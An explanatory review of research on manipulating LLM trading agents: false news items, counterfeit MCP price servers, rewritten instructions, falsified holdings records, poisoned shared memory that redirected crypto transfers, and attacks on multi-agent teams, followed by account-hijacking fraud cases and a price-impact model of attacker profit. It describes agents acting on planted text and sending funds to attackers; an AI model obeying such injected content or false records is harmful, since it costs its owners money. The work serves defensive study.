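GPT-4o stopped acting on false indicators and false agreement between sources, apparently because both contradicted real figures it could see. Invented events, which nothing it could see contradicted, still changed 93% of its decisions. GPT-5 handled invented events better, not acting on them for the two stocks in which it had no position, but they still reversed some or all of its decisions on the three stocks it owned. False indicators changed 60% of GPT-5's decisions but none of GPT-4o's.

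The GPT-5 figure is also noisier than the main results. GPT-5's randomness setting is fixed, so Wang and Saxena used the majority result of three runs as its baseline. Their null control covered only GPT-4o-mini, so some of the 45% may be ordinary variation.

The effect of a false news item could depend on how it appeared in the feed. In most runs, Wang and Saxena put it at the end of the news under a label marking it as adversarial. In a separate test, they put it at the top as an ordinary headline. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, changed 0% of its decisions with the labelled item and 46% with the ordinary headline. The rate rose from 34% to 60% for GPT-4o-mini and from 67% to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and stayed at 70% for GPT-4.1-mini.

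A real attacker won't label a false story, so Claude's 0% is weak evidence that it is safe in use. The experiment changed the label and the story's place in the feed together, so it can't separate their effects. The 62% headline figure comes from labelled items, so it is probably too low for a real feed. The blended test covered only invented events, though, and planted instructions might also work more than 14% of the time without a label.

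The September experiment gives some evidence that newer models can treat false news sceptically. Wang and Saxena replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, a forged press release about the technology company Emulex wiped $2.2 billion off its market value in 16 minutes. All three models sold everything, every time, in response to that hoax. Two others were the 2013 post from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account about explosions at the White House and a false report in 2023 of an explosion at the Pentagon. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of decisions on each, but GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, nearly always with the explanation that the report needed confirmation.

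An agent can seem sceptical of false news when it has only recognised an old hoax, which does not help it against a new one. Gemini did this with the original wording of the White House post. It sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies identified the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96%.

Zhang and Stadie tested five models current in 2026 on forecasting stocks, but didn't have them trade. When a false article pointed in the opposite direction from a model's original forecast, adding the article reversed the forecast in 75% of cases for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash, 83% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 87% for GPT-5.6 and 97% for Grok 4.20. A reversed forecast wouldn't necessarily lead to a trade, because a change from a tiny predicted gain to a tiny predicted loss may not be a reason to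 sell. But these results don't suggest that newer models solve the problem. None of the three studies tested GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol or Opus 4.8, the models in Robinhood's September demonstration.

### Whether the falsehood causes the change

Adding any new text might disturb a model's decision, even if the text is true or neutral. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that the null control in the October study doesn't test this, because it added no text. Their wording test comes closer, since it changed only how the claim was presented, but it covered just one stock and five runs.

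The forecasting studies have better controls. Lu and Zhang gave one small model five false articles arguing that an event would happen, and 74% of eligible forecasts crossed the 50% line. With a single false article, 56% crossed. Five balanced articles on the same topic moved 30% across, so extra text has a considerable effect by itself, but false text has a much larger one.

Zhang and Stadie compared a false article with a genuine one in the same place. Each stock decision was a forecast of up, down or no clear move. The false article changed 64% of these decisions, and the genuine one changed 22%. Running the system again with no new article reversed 17% of the forecasts that opposed the attacker. Without such a comparison, a study of forecasts could easily credit the attacker with changes that would have happened anyway.

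Real bad news may matter less to trading agents than these experiments suggest. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports that agents in simulated trading sold 31.4% of their holdings that had bad news and 20.3% of their other holdings. But agents that saw no headlines sold the stocks with bad news almost as often. In paired comparisons, the estimated effect of the headlines was 1.3 percentage points, with a range from −1.7 to +4.5 that includes no effect.

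This result conflicts with Wang and Saxena less than it may seem to. Real bad news often comes with a falling price, which an agent can react to without reading the news, and most of it is much less dramatic than an executive's arrest. An attacker can invent an event that is both dramatic and not reflected in the price. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that any negative story will move an agent.

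### Whether the agent sees the story, and what else it sees

Wang and Saxena measured what happens after a false news item enters an agent's feed. They also tested the item on three stocks alongside as many as 240 other headlines, and it still changed the agent's decision every time. However, those headlines were synthetic general market commentary drawn from a pool of only 12, and none disputed the false story.

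No test in the study included a genuine report that contradicted the false one. In practice a company may deny a rumour within minutes, and a good news feed would carry the denial. An agent might then hold back, or it might already have traded. The 62% figure therefore applies to a false story that nobody has answered yet. (It also applies to an agent working alone, and some arrangements of several agents lower the rate sharply.)

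An agent that searches for its own news may never find the false story. Zhang and Stadie added one false article to an archive of real news and let different systems search it. Four simple systems retrieved the article in 2% to 4% of runs, and a fifth retrieved it in 15%. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from published descriptions. These systems run many searches for each question, and they retrieved the article in about 90% of runs. Reading more widely improved their forecasts but also made them much more likely to read the false article.

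When the larger systems found the false article, they often combined it with other articles, which diluted its effect. When they searched for themselves, 33% of opposing forecasts in one system and 41% in the other switched to the false article's direction. The fifth simple system also reached 33%, but mostly through random variation, because it had rarely received the article.

### From changed decisions to lost money

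A changed trade may cost the account's owner a lot, very little or nothing. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) measured the cost in a simulation. The researchers altered genuine headlines in two ways that a human reader would not notice. One disguised the company's name so that the software failed to match the story to the stock. The other added invisible text that made the story seem negative.

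The language model did less here than it would in an AI trading agent. It matched headlines to companies and scored their tone, and a fixed formula combined that score with a price forecast to choose trades. In a simulation covering February 2024 to April 2025, the system traded ten large US stocks and gained 19.2% when the headlines were left unaltered. In each trial, Rizvani and colleagues altered the headlines about one stock on one day, then ran the simulation to the end.

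The worst trial, on Tesla news of 28 February 2024, lowered the final return by 17.7 percentage points. This loss covers the whole 14 months, although Rizvani and colleagues describe it as a loss of annual return. The average loss was 3.7 points with disguised names and 3.2 with hidden text. One day's headlines can matter this much because a different trade leaves the system with different holdings and cash, which affect every later trade. This can also help the victim, as when disguising Nvidia's name on 29 February 2024 raised the final return by 4.6 points.

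All of these figures come from FinBERT, a small model specialised in financial text. With GPT-5 instead, the worst loss was 7.6 points. With o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, the worst loss was 2.4 points and the average change was under one point, partly because o3 often recognised the disguised names. The 17.7-point loss was the worst day for the most vulnerable model, so it is a poor guide to what an agent on a current model would lose.

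In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted changed decisions, as Wang and Saxena do, and found a much lower rate of 26.67%. Their automated attacker made small false changes to real Bitcoin news and learned from the agent's reactions which changes worked. It ran daily for 60 days in March and April 2023, so the rate corresponds to 16 changed decisions out of 60. On average, 69% of the news items the agent retrieved were false.

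This attacker had more power than someone who can only post, because it could also alter the agent's standing instructions to bias its reasoning. Without that ability, it changed 14 decisions. Despite its extra power, the attacker did worse than Wang and Saxena's fixed posts, probably because a slightly altered story gives an agent less reason to trade than an invented scandal does. The two studies also used different agents, assets and periods, so their results (26.67% and 62%) can't be used to judge which method of attack is stronger. Giving the agent a summary of past price movements cut the number of changed decisions to 11, which is promising, but the sample was very small.

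The attack hardly affected the agent's profit. The agent returned 22.3% over the 60 days, compared with 23.5% on clean news. Three rival methods of writing false news changed fewer decisions and raised the return to between 40% and 53%, because the forced trades happened to make money in that market. Similarly, Zhang and Stadie found that their forecasters' average accuracy barely changed under attack. The forecasts followed the attacker's guesses, which were sometimes right. An owner who watches only the account balance could therefore miss an attack for weeks, or even conclude that the agent was doing well.

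## How corrupted tools, records and other agents change trades

When a false news story reaches a trading agent, most of what the agent reads is still true. Its prices, instructions and record of its holdings may contradict the story, or at least limit what the agent does next. An attacker with deeper access can falsify those too. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by corrupting one part of an agent at a time and letting it trade for a month.

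Each agent started with $5,000 in cash and no shares. It could trade about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, at replayed prices for October 2025. The simulation charged no fees and did not model slippage, the difference between a trade's expected and actual price.

Yan and colleagues tested an adaptive agent, which chooses what tools to call and when, and a procedural agent, which follows fixed stages of analysis, decision and order. With nothing corrupted, the adaptive agent returned 7.81% over the month. The procedural agent returned just under 1%, partly because it kept more than three-quarters of its money in cash.

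| Fault | Design | Return, clean → faulty | Largest drawdown | Highest concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered instructions | Adaptive | 7.81% → 0.89% | 2.33% → 8.12% | 39% → 100% |
| | Procedural | 0.91% → 0.57% | 1.59% → 1.83% | 19% → 16% |
| Poisoned position files | Adaptive | 7.81% → 1.88% | 2.33% → 3.41% | 39% → 43% |
| | Procedural | 0.99% → −0.17% | 1.53% → 1.74% | 16% → 15% |
| Falsified holdings | Adaptive | 7.81% → 9.83% | 2.33% → 3.12% | 39% → 63% |
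| | Procedural | 0.91% → −61.02% | 1.59% → 91.97% | 19% → 100% |

Drawdown is the fall from a peak to a later low, so an account that rises to $5,500 and then drops to $4,400 has a drawdown of 20%. Concentration is the share of the portfolio in its biggest single holding.

The small changes in the table may be noise. Yan and colleagues report one figure per condition, without the spread across repeated runs, and the procedural agent's clean return differs between their own tables. In a separate test with false news, the same design returned 5.83%. They call this close to the clean baseline, but it is about six times as high.

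### False prices and altered instructions

The false tool data came from a counterfeit MCP server that behaved normally until a set date and then returned invented prices and posts. This fault is missing from the table because Yan and colleagues describe a three-day episode and give no monthly return, drawdown or concentration for it.

On 22 October the server showed Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, both about 60% too low. The adaptive agent took this for a bargain and spent $1,900 of its $2,639 in cash on five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day the server showed prices of about $521 and $258, and the agent sold everything to lock in the gain. On 24 October it made no trade and reported that it still held the nine Apple shares it had sold.

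Yan and colleagues call the last step a hallucination, meaning that the agent lost track of its own sale. But according to their log, that day's input included a portfolio reconciliation that still showed some of the holdings. If the agent read this, it may have relied on a false record rather than forgotten the sale.

The agent could not have made its large paper profit in a real account. A false price from its price tool can prompt an order, but an exchange fills that order at the market price. At the true prices, those 14 shares would have cost about $4,800, nearly twice the agent's cash, so a broker would have rejected at least part of the purchase.

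For the next fault, the researchers rewrote the agent's standing instructions to reverse its buy and sell signals. They call this prompt injection, but it requires much more access than planting a command in a forum post. An intruder in the operator's control panel would have that access.

The adaptive agent made 391 trades, up from 47, and at one point had nearly all its money in one stock. Its return fell to 0.89%, and fees and slippage would have reduced it further. The procedural agent traded about as often as before, and its return barely changed. The discipline of its fixed stages may explain this, but an agent that mostly holds cash also has less to lose from a bad signal.

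### False records of what the agent owns

Many agents keep a file of their positions and read it at the start of each session. Yan and colleagues periodically added invented trades to this file, with plausible times and prices. According to the false entries, the agent had sold what it owned and bought other stocks.

The adaptive agent's return fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, but its drawdown rose by only about one percentage point, so the account's owner would have seen a mediocre month. The losses built up gradually as the agent made decisions that were reasonable for a portfolio it didn't hold.

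The worst result came from a simpler falsehood. Yan and colleagues altered the function that reports current holdings so that, at every step, it falsely reported that the procedural agent still owned a certain stock. They left the true trading record untouched.

To see why this is so damaging, suppose an agent owns 20 shares of the carmaker and wants to own 10. It sells 10. Normally its next reading shows 10 shares, so it stops. If the reading is stuck at 20, the agent sells another 10, and then another 10. After t rounds of selling s shares, its true holding is

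h(t) = h(0) − s × t

where h(0) is the number of shares it started with. After five rounds the carmaker agent has 20 − 50 = −30 shares. In other words, it has sold 30 borrowed shares that it must eventually buy back, which is known as a short position. If the price then rises from $10 to $12, buying them back costs $60 more. There is no upper limit on such a loss, because there is no upper limit on the price.

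The procedural agent did much the same in a rising market. Its cash balance grew with every sale, but the cost of buying the shares back grew faster. It ended the month with $1,928.82.

That is a loss of 61.42% on $5,000, but the results table gives 61.02%, which would leave about $1,949. The figures would agree if Yan and colleagues had calculated the percentage from a starting value of about $4,948, but they mention no such value. The $20 difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

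The account lost most of its value, yet the table gives it a positive Sharpe ratio (the average return divided by the variability of returns) of 1.98. This is not necessarily an error, because the average return can be positive even when an account loses money overall. An account that falls 90% and then gains 290% has an average return of +100%, but only 39% of the original money is left. This account fell 92% from its peak before partly recovering, so its later percentage gains were measured from a very small balance.

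The 61% loss also depends on heavy borrowing. On average, the agent's positions were worth about 6.5 times the value of its portfolio. A broker would normally demand more collateral or close the position well before it grew that large, and an account that bars short selling would have stopped the agent from selling once it held no shares. The result shows how the error compounds, but it is a poor estimate of what a retail customer would lose.

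For the adaptive agent, Yan and colleagues reversed the lie and told the agent that it owned none of the target stock, so it kept buying. Its return rose from 7.81% to 9.83% because prices rose that month, but its biggest holding reached 63% of the portfolio and its volatility rose by nearly half. This failure does not require short selling. The owner would have seen a better month than usual, even though an outsider could rely on the agent to keep buying one stock.

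Yan and colleagues conclude that fixed stages protect an agent from false news but not from false records. Their evidence about records is stronger. Their claim about news relies on the 5.83% return, for which they give no matching run with genuine news. Comparing the agent's holdings with the broker's own records would expose errors caused by false records.

### False memories

A broker can confirm how many shares an agent owns, but it has no copy of the agent's past conversations or notes about its owner's wishes. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), Patlan, Sheng and colleagues from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation tested what an attacker can do with such records in ElizaOS, an open-source framework for crypto agents. An ElizaOS agent keeps a single memory for all its users and platforms.

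The researchers started with ordinary prompt injection. In a reply on X, they asked the agent for a small transfer, and it sent 0.001 ether to the attacker's address. They did this first on a test network, where the coins have no value, and then on the main Ethereum network with real money. They then stopped the attack by telling the model to treat posts as data and to refuse harmful requests inside them.

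It didn't stop an attack that used a false memory. The researchers sent the agent a message on Discord, a chat platform, that left a false record in the shared memory. When another user later asked the agent on X for an ordinary transfer, the agent sent the ether to the attacker. The attacker only needed to be able to message the agent on Discord, and the victim couldn't see what was in the agent's memory. This transfer happened on the test network, so the study's real-money transfer is evidence for prompt injection, not memory poisoning.

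Patlan and colleagues also redirected a test transfer by writing directly to another agent's memory database. That attack requires much deeper access to the system.

A false memory is hard for the model to reject because it looks like the agent's own history. The warning covers strangers' posts, but a past transfer in the agent's records looks like one its owner has already approved. A genuine record could also help an attacker. If the owner had recently made a real transfer through another channel, no version of the warning on X blocked a malicious request.

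The researchers then compared the two attacks on simulated crypto tasks. One set had 78 trading tasks, such as checking a price and placing an order, with five attacks on each. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. For these results, the instructions warned the model about risky content in both its memory and its tools.

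| Model | Prompt injection | False memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.3% | 57% |

Better models almost never followed injected instructions but still acted on false memories more than half the time. The comparison somewhat favours the memory attack, though. Patlan and colleagues put each false memory straight into the model's input, so the rates apply only once the attacker has planted the memory and the agent has retrieved it. The injected instructions also used a conspicuous wrapper from a public benchmark, which stronger models may have recognised easily.

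Telling agents to ask the user for confirmation before any transaction lowered the false-memory rate for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 36%, but it also left some agents unable to complete most tasks. With no attack under way, GPT-4o completed 11 of the 78 trading tasks, down from 68 under the default instructions, presumably because the test had no user to confirm transactions.

Extra training on examples of false memories worked better. On a smaller set of single-step tasks, it cut the success rate of attacks on an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model remained as useful as before. However, real trading takes many steps, and the training examples resembled the attacks in the test.

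All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, but more recent work suggests that newer models have the same problem. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems on 155 long sequences of office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. They added one malicious passage to one tool result, then had the agent continue ordinary work in new sessions. For the passage to have any later effect, the memory system had to keep it, a search of the memory had to retrieve it, and it had to change what the agent did.

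All five memory systems were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the passage to a particular system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%. Yang and colleagues also tracked how a false memory spreads. An agent that acts on one may save a record of its action and treat that record as further evidence in later sessions. Deleting the original entry doesn't remove these later records.

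*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that write to memory and retrieve from it more aggressively are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning. The tests didn't include trading, but a trading agent that logs its reason for every order and reads the log each morning does a lot of both.

### Whether a team of agents filters manipulation

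Developers of trading systems often divide the work among several agents. Analyst agents read the news, social media and market data. Researchers argue for and against a trade, a trader proposes one, and a risk manager approves or changes it. Ideally, one agent catches what another missed, but each agent reads what the others write, so a false claim that gets past the first agent may look more credible to the next.

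Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacked each role in such a team. They tested the attacks on 305 trading decisions for Bitcoin and four large US stocks (Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), covering the 61 trading days of the first quarter of 2026. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and its smaller version.

Their attack success rate is stricter than the one Wang and Saxena used for single agents, which counted any changed decision. Na and colleagues count an attack only if the team makes the exact decision the attacker wanted, and leave out days when it would have done so anyway:

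ASR = (days when the clean decision differs from the target and the attacked decision matches it) / (days when the clean decision differs from the target)

Without an attack, the team chose to buy 122 times out of 305, so an attacker who wanted it to buy could change its decision at most 183 times.

| Agent attacked | What the attacker changed | Sell attacks | Buy attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | A tenth of its articles | 21.8% | 19.1% |
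| Social media analyst | A tenth of its posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | Its instructions | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | Its objective | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | Text added to its input | 95.5% | 98.9% |

The attacks on the analysts need only the ability to publish text that they will read. The other three need access inside the system.

In this team the risk manager also made the final decision, so nobody could correct it afterwards. The last row therefore doesn't show that risk managers are unusually easy to fool. Na and colleagues make the same point and add that this role faced a different kind of attack. The trader acts one step earlier, yet attacks on it had the lowest success rates, possibly because an uncompromised risk manager overruled its bad proposals.

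More false news didn't make up for the lack of inside access. When the share of fabricated articles rose from 10% to 80%, the success rate for buy attacks rose only from 19.1% to 30.6%.

### Why a changed decision may cost nothing

Na and colleagues also estimated what each changed decision would cost an account of $100,000. They took the decisions the team made without attacks over the quarter, replaced one day's decision with the one it made under attack, and compared the final balances. The median successful attack on the risk manager changed the balance by $0.

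The trading rules explain much of this. The simulated account was always either fully invested in one asset or fully in cash. If it had bought Nvidia on Monday and the attacker turned Wednesday's hold into a buy, the account had no cash left to spend, so nothing happened. Turning the hold into a sell would make the account sell its shares, but the cost would depend on how the price moved before the team next bought. If the price fell before then, the attack would save the owner money.

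The attack that worked most often didn't lose the owner the most money. Attacks on the risk manager worked 97% of the time and lost the owner an average of $43 per attempt, while attacks on a researcher worked 48% of the time but lost an average of $60. Attacks on the trader gained the owner $40 on average because of a few lucky days, but the typical successful one lost $85.

These are tiny amounts for a $100,000 account, but they result from one bad decision in three months of otherwise honest trading. Attacks that continued for the full three months did more harm. A simpler team, whose analysts vote, beat buying and holding the same assets by 12.3 percentage points when it was not attacked, but by only 0.3 points when a tenth of its news articles were falsified.

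### Votes, chains and debates

The voting team comes from a second experiment, in which Na and colleagues kept three analysts and tested four ways of turning their reports into a decision. In the first, a single agent reads all three reports and decides. In the second, each analyst passes its work to the next in a chain. In the third, the analysts revise their reports after reading one another's. The fourth uses a majority vote.

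They summarised their expectations in a score for how much of a false signal should survive:

S = (1 − p) / (1 + k)

Here k is the number of extra stages that combine or revise reports before the decision, and p is 1 for a vote and 0 otherwise. The single decision-maker scores 1, the chain 1/2, peer revision 1/3 and the vote 0. The idea is that each extra stage dilutes a false report and a vote discards it.

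The researchers devised the score after seeing the results. For GPT-4.1, its correlation with the average success rates of the four layouts is 0.85, but that is based on only four data points. Across the individual test runs, the correlation is only 0.18.

The voting rule shows why the score fails. Two of the three analysts' votes decide a trade, so an attacker who controls one vote needs only one honest analyst who already agrees. On 44.6% of the days when the clean GPT-4.1 team would not have bought, at least one honest analyst voted to buy. False news made the team buy on 44.2% of those days, almost exactly the share this rule predicts. False news made the same team sell in only 0.7% of attempts, presumably because honest analysts rarely voted to sell. When the attacker influenced two analysts, buy attacks succeeded 68.7% of the time.

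A vote therefore protects an account when the honest analysts agree, but much less when they are split. An attacker could wait for a day when they disagree about a stock.

All four team layouts still resisted attacks better than a single agent. With GPT-4.1, buy attacks succeeded 70.2% of the time against a single agent and 29.1% to 48.1% of the time against the teams. The benefit was smaller with Qwen3, a Chinese open model, where the attacks succeeded 87.9% of the time against a single agent and 60.1% to 82.2% of the time against the teams.

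Wang and Saxena designed three layouts and tested them with false information on eight stocks, using 200 attacked runs for each. Every layout ended with the same trader.

| Layout | How it works | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Reads everything and decides | 75% |
| Aggregator | Three analysts report to an aggregator, which briefs the trader | 9% |
| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which briefs the trader | 28% |
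| Debate | Three analysts discuss for two rounds, then the trader reads the record | 74% |

These rates compare each team's decisions with those the single agent would have made on honest news. When each team is instead compared with its own decisions on honest news, the aggregator layout's decisions changed 9.5% of the time, the chain's 31% and the debate's 83.5%.

The false story reappeared in at least one intermediate agent's output in every run, under every layout. With an aggregator or a risk evaluator, however, the trader received a hedged summary that weighed the claim against other evidence, and it usually decided not to act. In the debate, the analysts picked up the claim from one another until all three seemed to support it, so the trader saw three matching opinions that all traced back to a single false post.

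The aggregator's 9% may make it look better than it is. On honest news, the single agent would have traded only one of the eight stocks, and the aggregator team made the same eight decisions. A team that hesitated to act on any dramatic report, true or false, would also score well here. The experiment didn't test whether the team would still act on genuine breaking news, as an owner would want.

Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, found a similar benefit when they measured returns. Using GPT-4o-mini, they replayed November 2021 with a social media feed about Apple flooded with negative posts, and varied the share of false posts from 15% to 75%. Across that range, the attack lowered a single agent's return by 5.2 to 6.2 percentage points. A team with one coordinator lost 0.6 to 4.4 points. A team with two coordinators, one told to look for reasons to buy and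 the other for reasons to sell, lost at most 1.3 points.

The result for the ordinary coordinator was only partly replicated on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. Once false posts made up 60% of what the team read, the ordinary coordinator lost slightly more than the single agent, while the pair with opposing briefs lost less than a point. Giving agents different jobs seems to matter more than adding another agent. But Sua and colleagues tested only one stock in one month, and the same negative posts might have saved the team money in a falling market.

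### Why the two main studies largely agree

The two larger studies seem to contradict each other. Na and colleagues conclude that no layout is inherently robust and report attack success rates of up to 98.9%. Wang and Saxena report that an aggregator cuts attack success to 9%.

Most of the conflict between these results is explained by which agent each attack reached. Wang and Saxena's attacker could only publish text and did not control the trader that made the final decision, and the false story stopped at that trader. Na and colleagues got their highest rates by attacking the final decision-maker. Controlling that agent defeated the whole team, as expected if an honest final agent does most of the filtering.

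The results are also much closer when both attackers can only publish. The closest match to Wang and Saxena's aggregator is the layout in which one agent reads three reports and decides. Against that layout on GPT-4.1, false news succeeded 5.6% of the time for sell attacks and 23.6% for buy attacks. Instructions hidden in social media posts succeeded more often, at 21.0% and 33.2%. Both of those rates are higher than Wang and Saxena's 9%, but their layout has an extra stage, an aggregator before the trader, and their attacks used false information rather than planted commands.

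Both studies also give reason to doubt that discussion among equals helps. In Wang and Saxena's study, agents that debated were no safer than a single agent. In Na and colleagues' tests with Qwen3, false news made the team sell 29.0% of the time when analysts revised their reports after reading each other's, and 16.7% when one agent simply read all three reports. With GPT-4.1, the figures were 1.7% when analysts revised their reports and 5.6% when one agent read them all, so a layout that protects an account with one model may not protect it with another.

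## How an attacker profits from steered trades

To profit from steering an agent into buying a stock, an attacker has to be one of the sellers, which usually means owning the stock beforehand. An attacker who expects agents to sell can instead sell borrowed shares first and buy them back after the price falls. Either position requires money and a brokerage account, and it can lose money if the agents don't react.

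Since nobody has publicly confirmed such a case with AI agents, the best guide is an older fraud in which thieves log in to victims' brokerage accounts and place the buy orders themselves.

### Hijacked brokerage accounts

In 2025, thieves who hijacked Japanese brokerage accounts found a way to profit without withdrawing money. They sold the customer's holdings and spent the proceeds on obscure stocks, apparently so that they could sell their own shares in those stocks at a higher price. One of the stocks normally traded tens of thousands of shares a day, but 4.46 million changed hands on 26 March 2025. *Securities Trading Accounts Compromised; Further Attacks Expected* explains that withdrawing the money would have required a bank account in the victim's name, which had made the accounts seem safe from thieves. The regulator had not confirmed any withdrawals from hijacked accounts when The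 Nation published *1,454 Stock transactions via hacked accounts found in Japan*, an early report on the wave.

That regulator publishes monthly counts in the Financial Services Agency's *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (2026). Added up by quarter, they show how quickly the wave rose and fell:

| Quarter | Break-ins | Break-ins that led to trades | Sold | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 2,562 | 1,038 | ¥18bn | ¥15bn |
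| Apr–Jun 2025 | 10,752 | 6,387 | ¥301bn | ¥263bn |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 2,871 | 1,778 | ¥58bn | ¥54bn |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 1,521 | 648 | ¥18bn | ¥15bn |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 703 | 438 | ¥32bn | ¥28bn |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 707 | 309 | ¥10bn | ¥9bn |

In 2025, intruders sold about ¥395 billion of securities (roughly $2.8 billion) and bought about ¥347 billion. These amounts are the value of the trades, not customers' losses, according to Security Affairs. Some press figures are larger, such as the ¥711 billion for January to October 2025 in *2 Chinese Arrested over Securities Account Hijacking*. That figure appears to add sales and purchases together, which would count much of the same money twice.

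The brokers' main remedy was stronger login checks. These would do little against an attacker who steers an AI agent with false news, because the agent's owner has already logged it in properly.

US brokers have seen the same fraud. FINRA, the industry body that supervises them, describes a "new trend" in its *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). An intruder sells the investments in a customer's account and buys shares in a small company that is already being used for a pump-and-dump. In some of these schemes, a few foreign accounts have acquired a large part of the company's publicly traded shares beforehand. US prosecutors and regulators have alleged versions of this combination of account takeover and pump-and-dump going back to 2014, though it may be new to these particular schemes.

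In *Filing of a Criminal Charge Regarding Market Manipulation Case Involving Unauthorized Access* (2025), Japan's Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission accused L&H, a company that dealt in precious metals and securities, and its director of working with unidentified people who had broken into other customers' accounts. On the afternoon of 17 March 2025, L&H and ten hijacked accounts bought 1,394,300 shares of Wilson Learning Worldwide, a company listed in Tokyo. L&H also sold 527,600 shares to hijacked accounts in trades arranged in advance. According to the Tokyo District Court (2026), the price rose from ¥84 to ¥110 in about two hours, and L&H then sold 722,900 shares in roughly three minutes.

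The court gave the director a suspended three-year sentence and ordered him and the company to forfeit ¥78,073,200. That equals 722,900 shares at ¥108 each, the entire proceeds of the final sale. The profit was presumably much smaller. If L&H had paid ¥84 for each of those shares, it would have made about ¥17 million, or some $120,000. The director had also put ¥100 million at risk, some of it borrowed from relatives and acquaintances.

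The gap between proceeds and profit is even wider in a US case. The SEC (2025) alleges that Dmitrii Kushnarev, a Russian national, traded alongside hackers between 2014 and 2021 in at least 380 securities, using more than 100 bank and brokerage accounts opened under false identities. His trades brought in about $31 million but made a net profit of about $1.5 million, or under $4,000 per security.

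The SEC says that from 2019 Kushnarev mostly sold options directly to the hacked accounts. An option is a right to buy or sell a stock at a fixed price, and he chose thinly traded ones that would have paid nothing at the stock's current price. Because the hacked accounts bought them from him for far too much, he didn't need to raise a price and then find a buyer.

Owning a large block of shares beforehand seems to matter more than the number of hijacked accounts. In an earlier case, the SEC (2022) alleged that hackers used just 31 accounts to buy stock in two tiny companies, and that people who already controlled large blocks of both stocks sold their shares for more than $1 million. This figure is also proceeds rather than profit.

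An attacker can make far more money by persuading people to buy a stock than by hijacking their accounts. The Department of Justice charged two men over a 2025 pump-and-dump in Ostin Technology that persuaded ordinary investors through social media, and put the net gain to them and their co-conspirators at over $100 million. An agent that acts on false news is more like those investors than like a hijacked account, because the attacker can't choose the size, price or timing of its order. But one post can reach many agents, while a thief needs a separate login for every account.

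### How far the price moves

Price impact is how far an order itself moves the price. The simplest model makes it linear:

P = P₀ + λQ

Here P₀ is the starting price, Q is the number of shares bought minus the number sold, and λ is how much the price changes for each share in Q.

Suppose an attacker owns 100,000 shares of a thinly traded stock, bought at $1 each, and λ is $0.000002. A false story leads 500 agents to buy 1,000 shares each. Their purchases raise the price by 500,000 × $0.000002 = $1, to $2. The agents pay $1.50 per share on average, or $750,000 in total.

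The attacker then sells 100,000 shares, which pushes the price down from $2.00 to $1.80, so the average sale price is $1.90. The attacker receives $190,000 for shares that cost $100,000, a profit of $90,000. If the price then returns to $1, the agents hold $500,000 of stock that cost them $750,000, a loss of $250,000.

The attacker gets only 36% of what the agents lose. The other $160,000 goes to others in the market, mainly people who already owned the stock and sold it to the agents at inflated prices. Because these sellers also profit, the attacker is harder to identify. In the Japanese wave, brokers said they couldn't tell who had pushed up a price on purpose and who had profited by luck.

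For an attacker holding h shares bought at the starting price, the general formulas are:

attacker's profit = λh(Q − h/2)

agents' loss = λQ²/2

An attacker who owns no shares makes nothing, however many agents buy. The table shows how the attacker's profit changes with the number of agents or the stock. In every row, the attacker owns 100,000 shares and each agent buys 1,000.

| Stock | λ | Agents | Peak price | Attacker's profit | Agents' loss |
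|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinly traded | $0.000002 | 500 | $2.00 | $90,000 | $250,000 |
| Thinly traded | $0.000002 | 50 | $1.10 | $0 | $2,500 |
| Less thinly traded | $0.0000001 | 500 | $1.05 | $4,500 | $12,500 |
| Heavily traded | $0.000000002 | 500 | $1.001 | $90 | $250 |

In the heavily traded stock, the same purchases raise the price by a tenth of a cent. The spread, the gap between the market's buying and selling prices, would probably wipe out the attacker's $90 gain. With only 50 agents, the attack fails even in the thinly traded stock, because the attacker's own selling pushes the price from $1.10 down to $0.90.

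The third row uses the impact figure that Wang and Saxena assume for a thinly traded stock, and it's probably closer to the truth than the first. In the Wilson Learning case, the price rose ¥26 on purchases of 1,394,300 shares, or about $0.00000013 for each share bought. This calculation is crude, because some of the purchases were from L&H itself and other traders may have joined in, but it suggests that the $90,000 example describes an exceptionally thin stock.

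The same case gives a rough idea of how many agents an attacker would need. L&H and the hijacked accounts bought about $1 million worth of shares. Robinhood's agentic accounts hold around $1,700 on average, so about 600 of them would have to spend everything they had to match those purchases. That is a small fraction of the 150,000 accounts Robinhood reported in September, but the agents on all 600 would have to be able and inclined to buy the same obscure stock.

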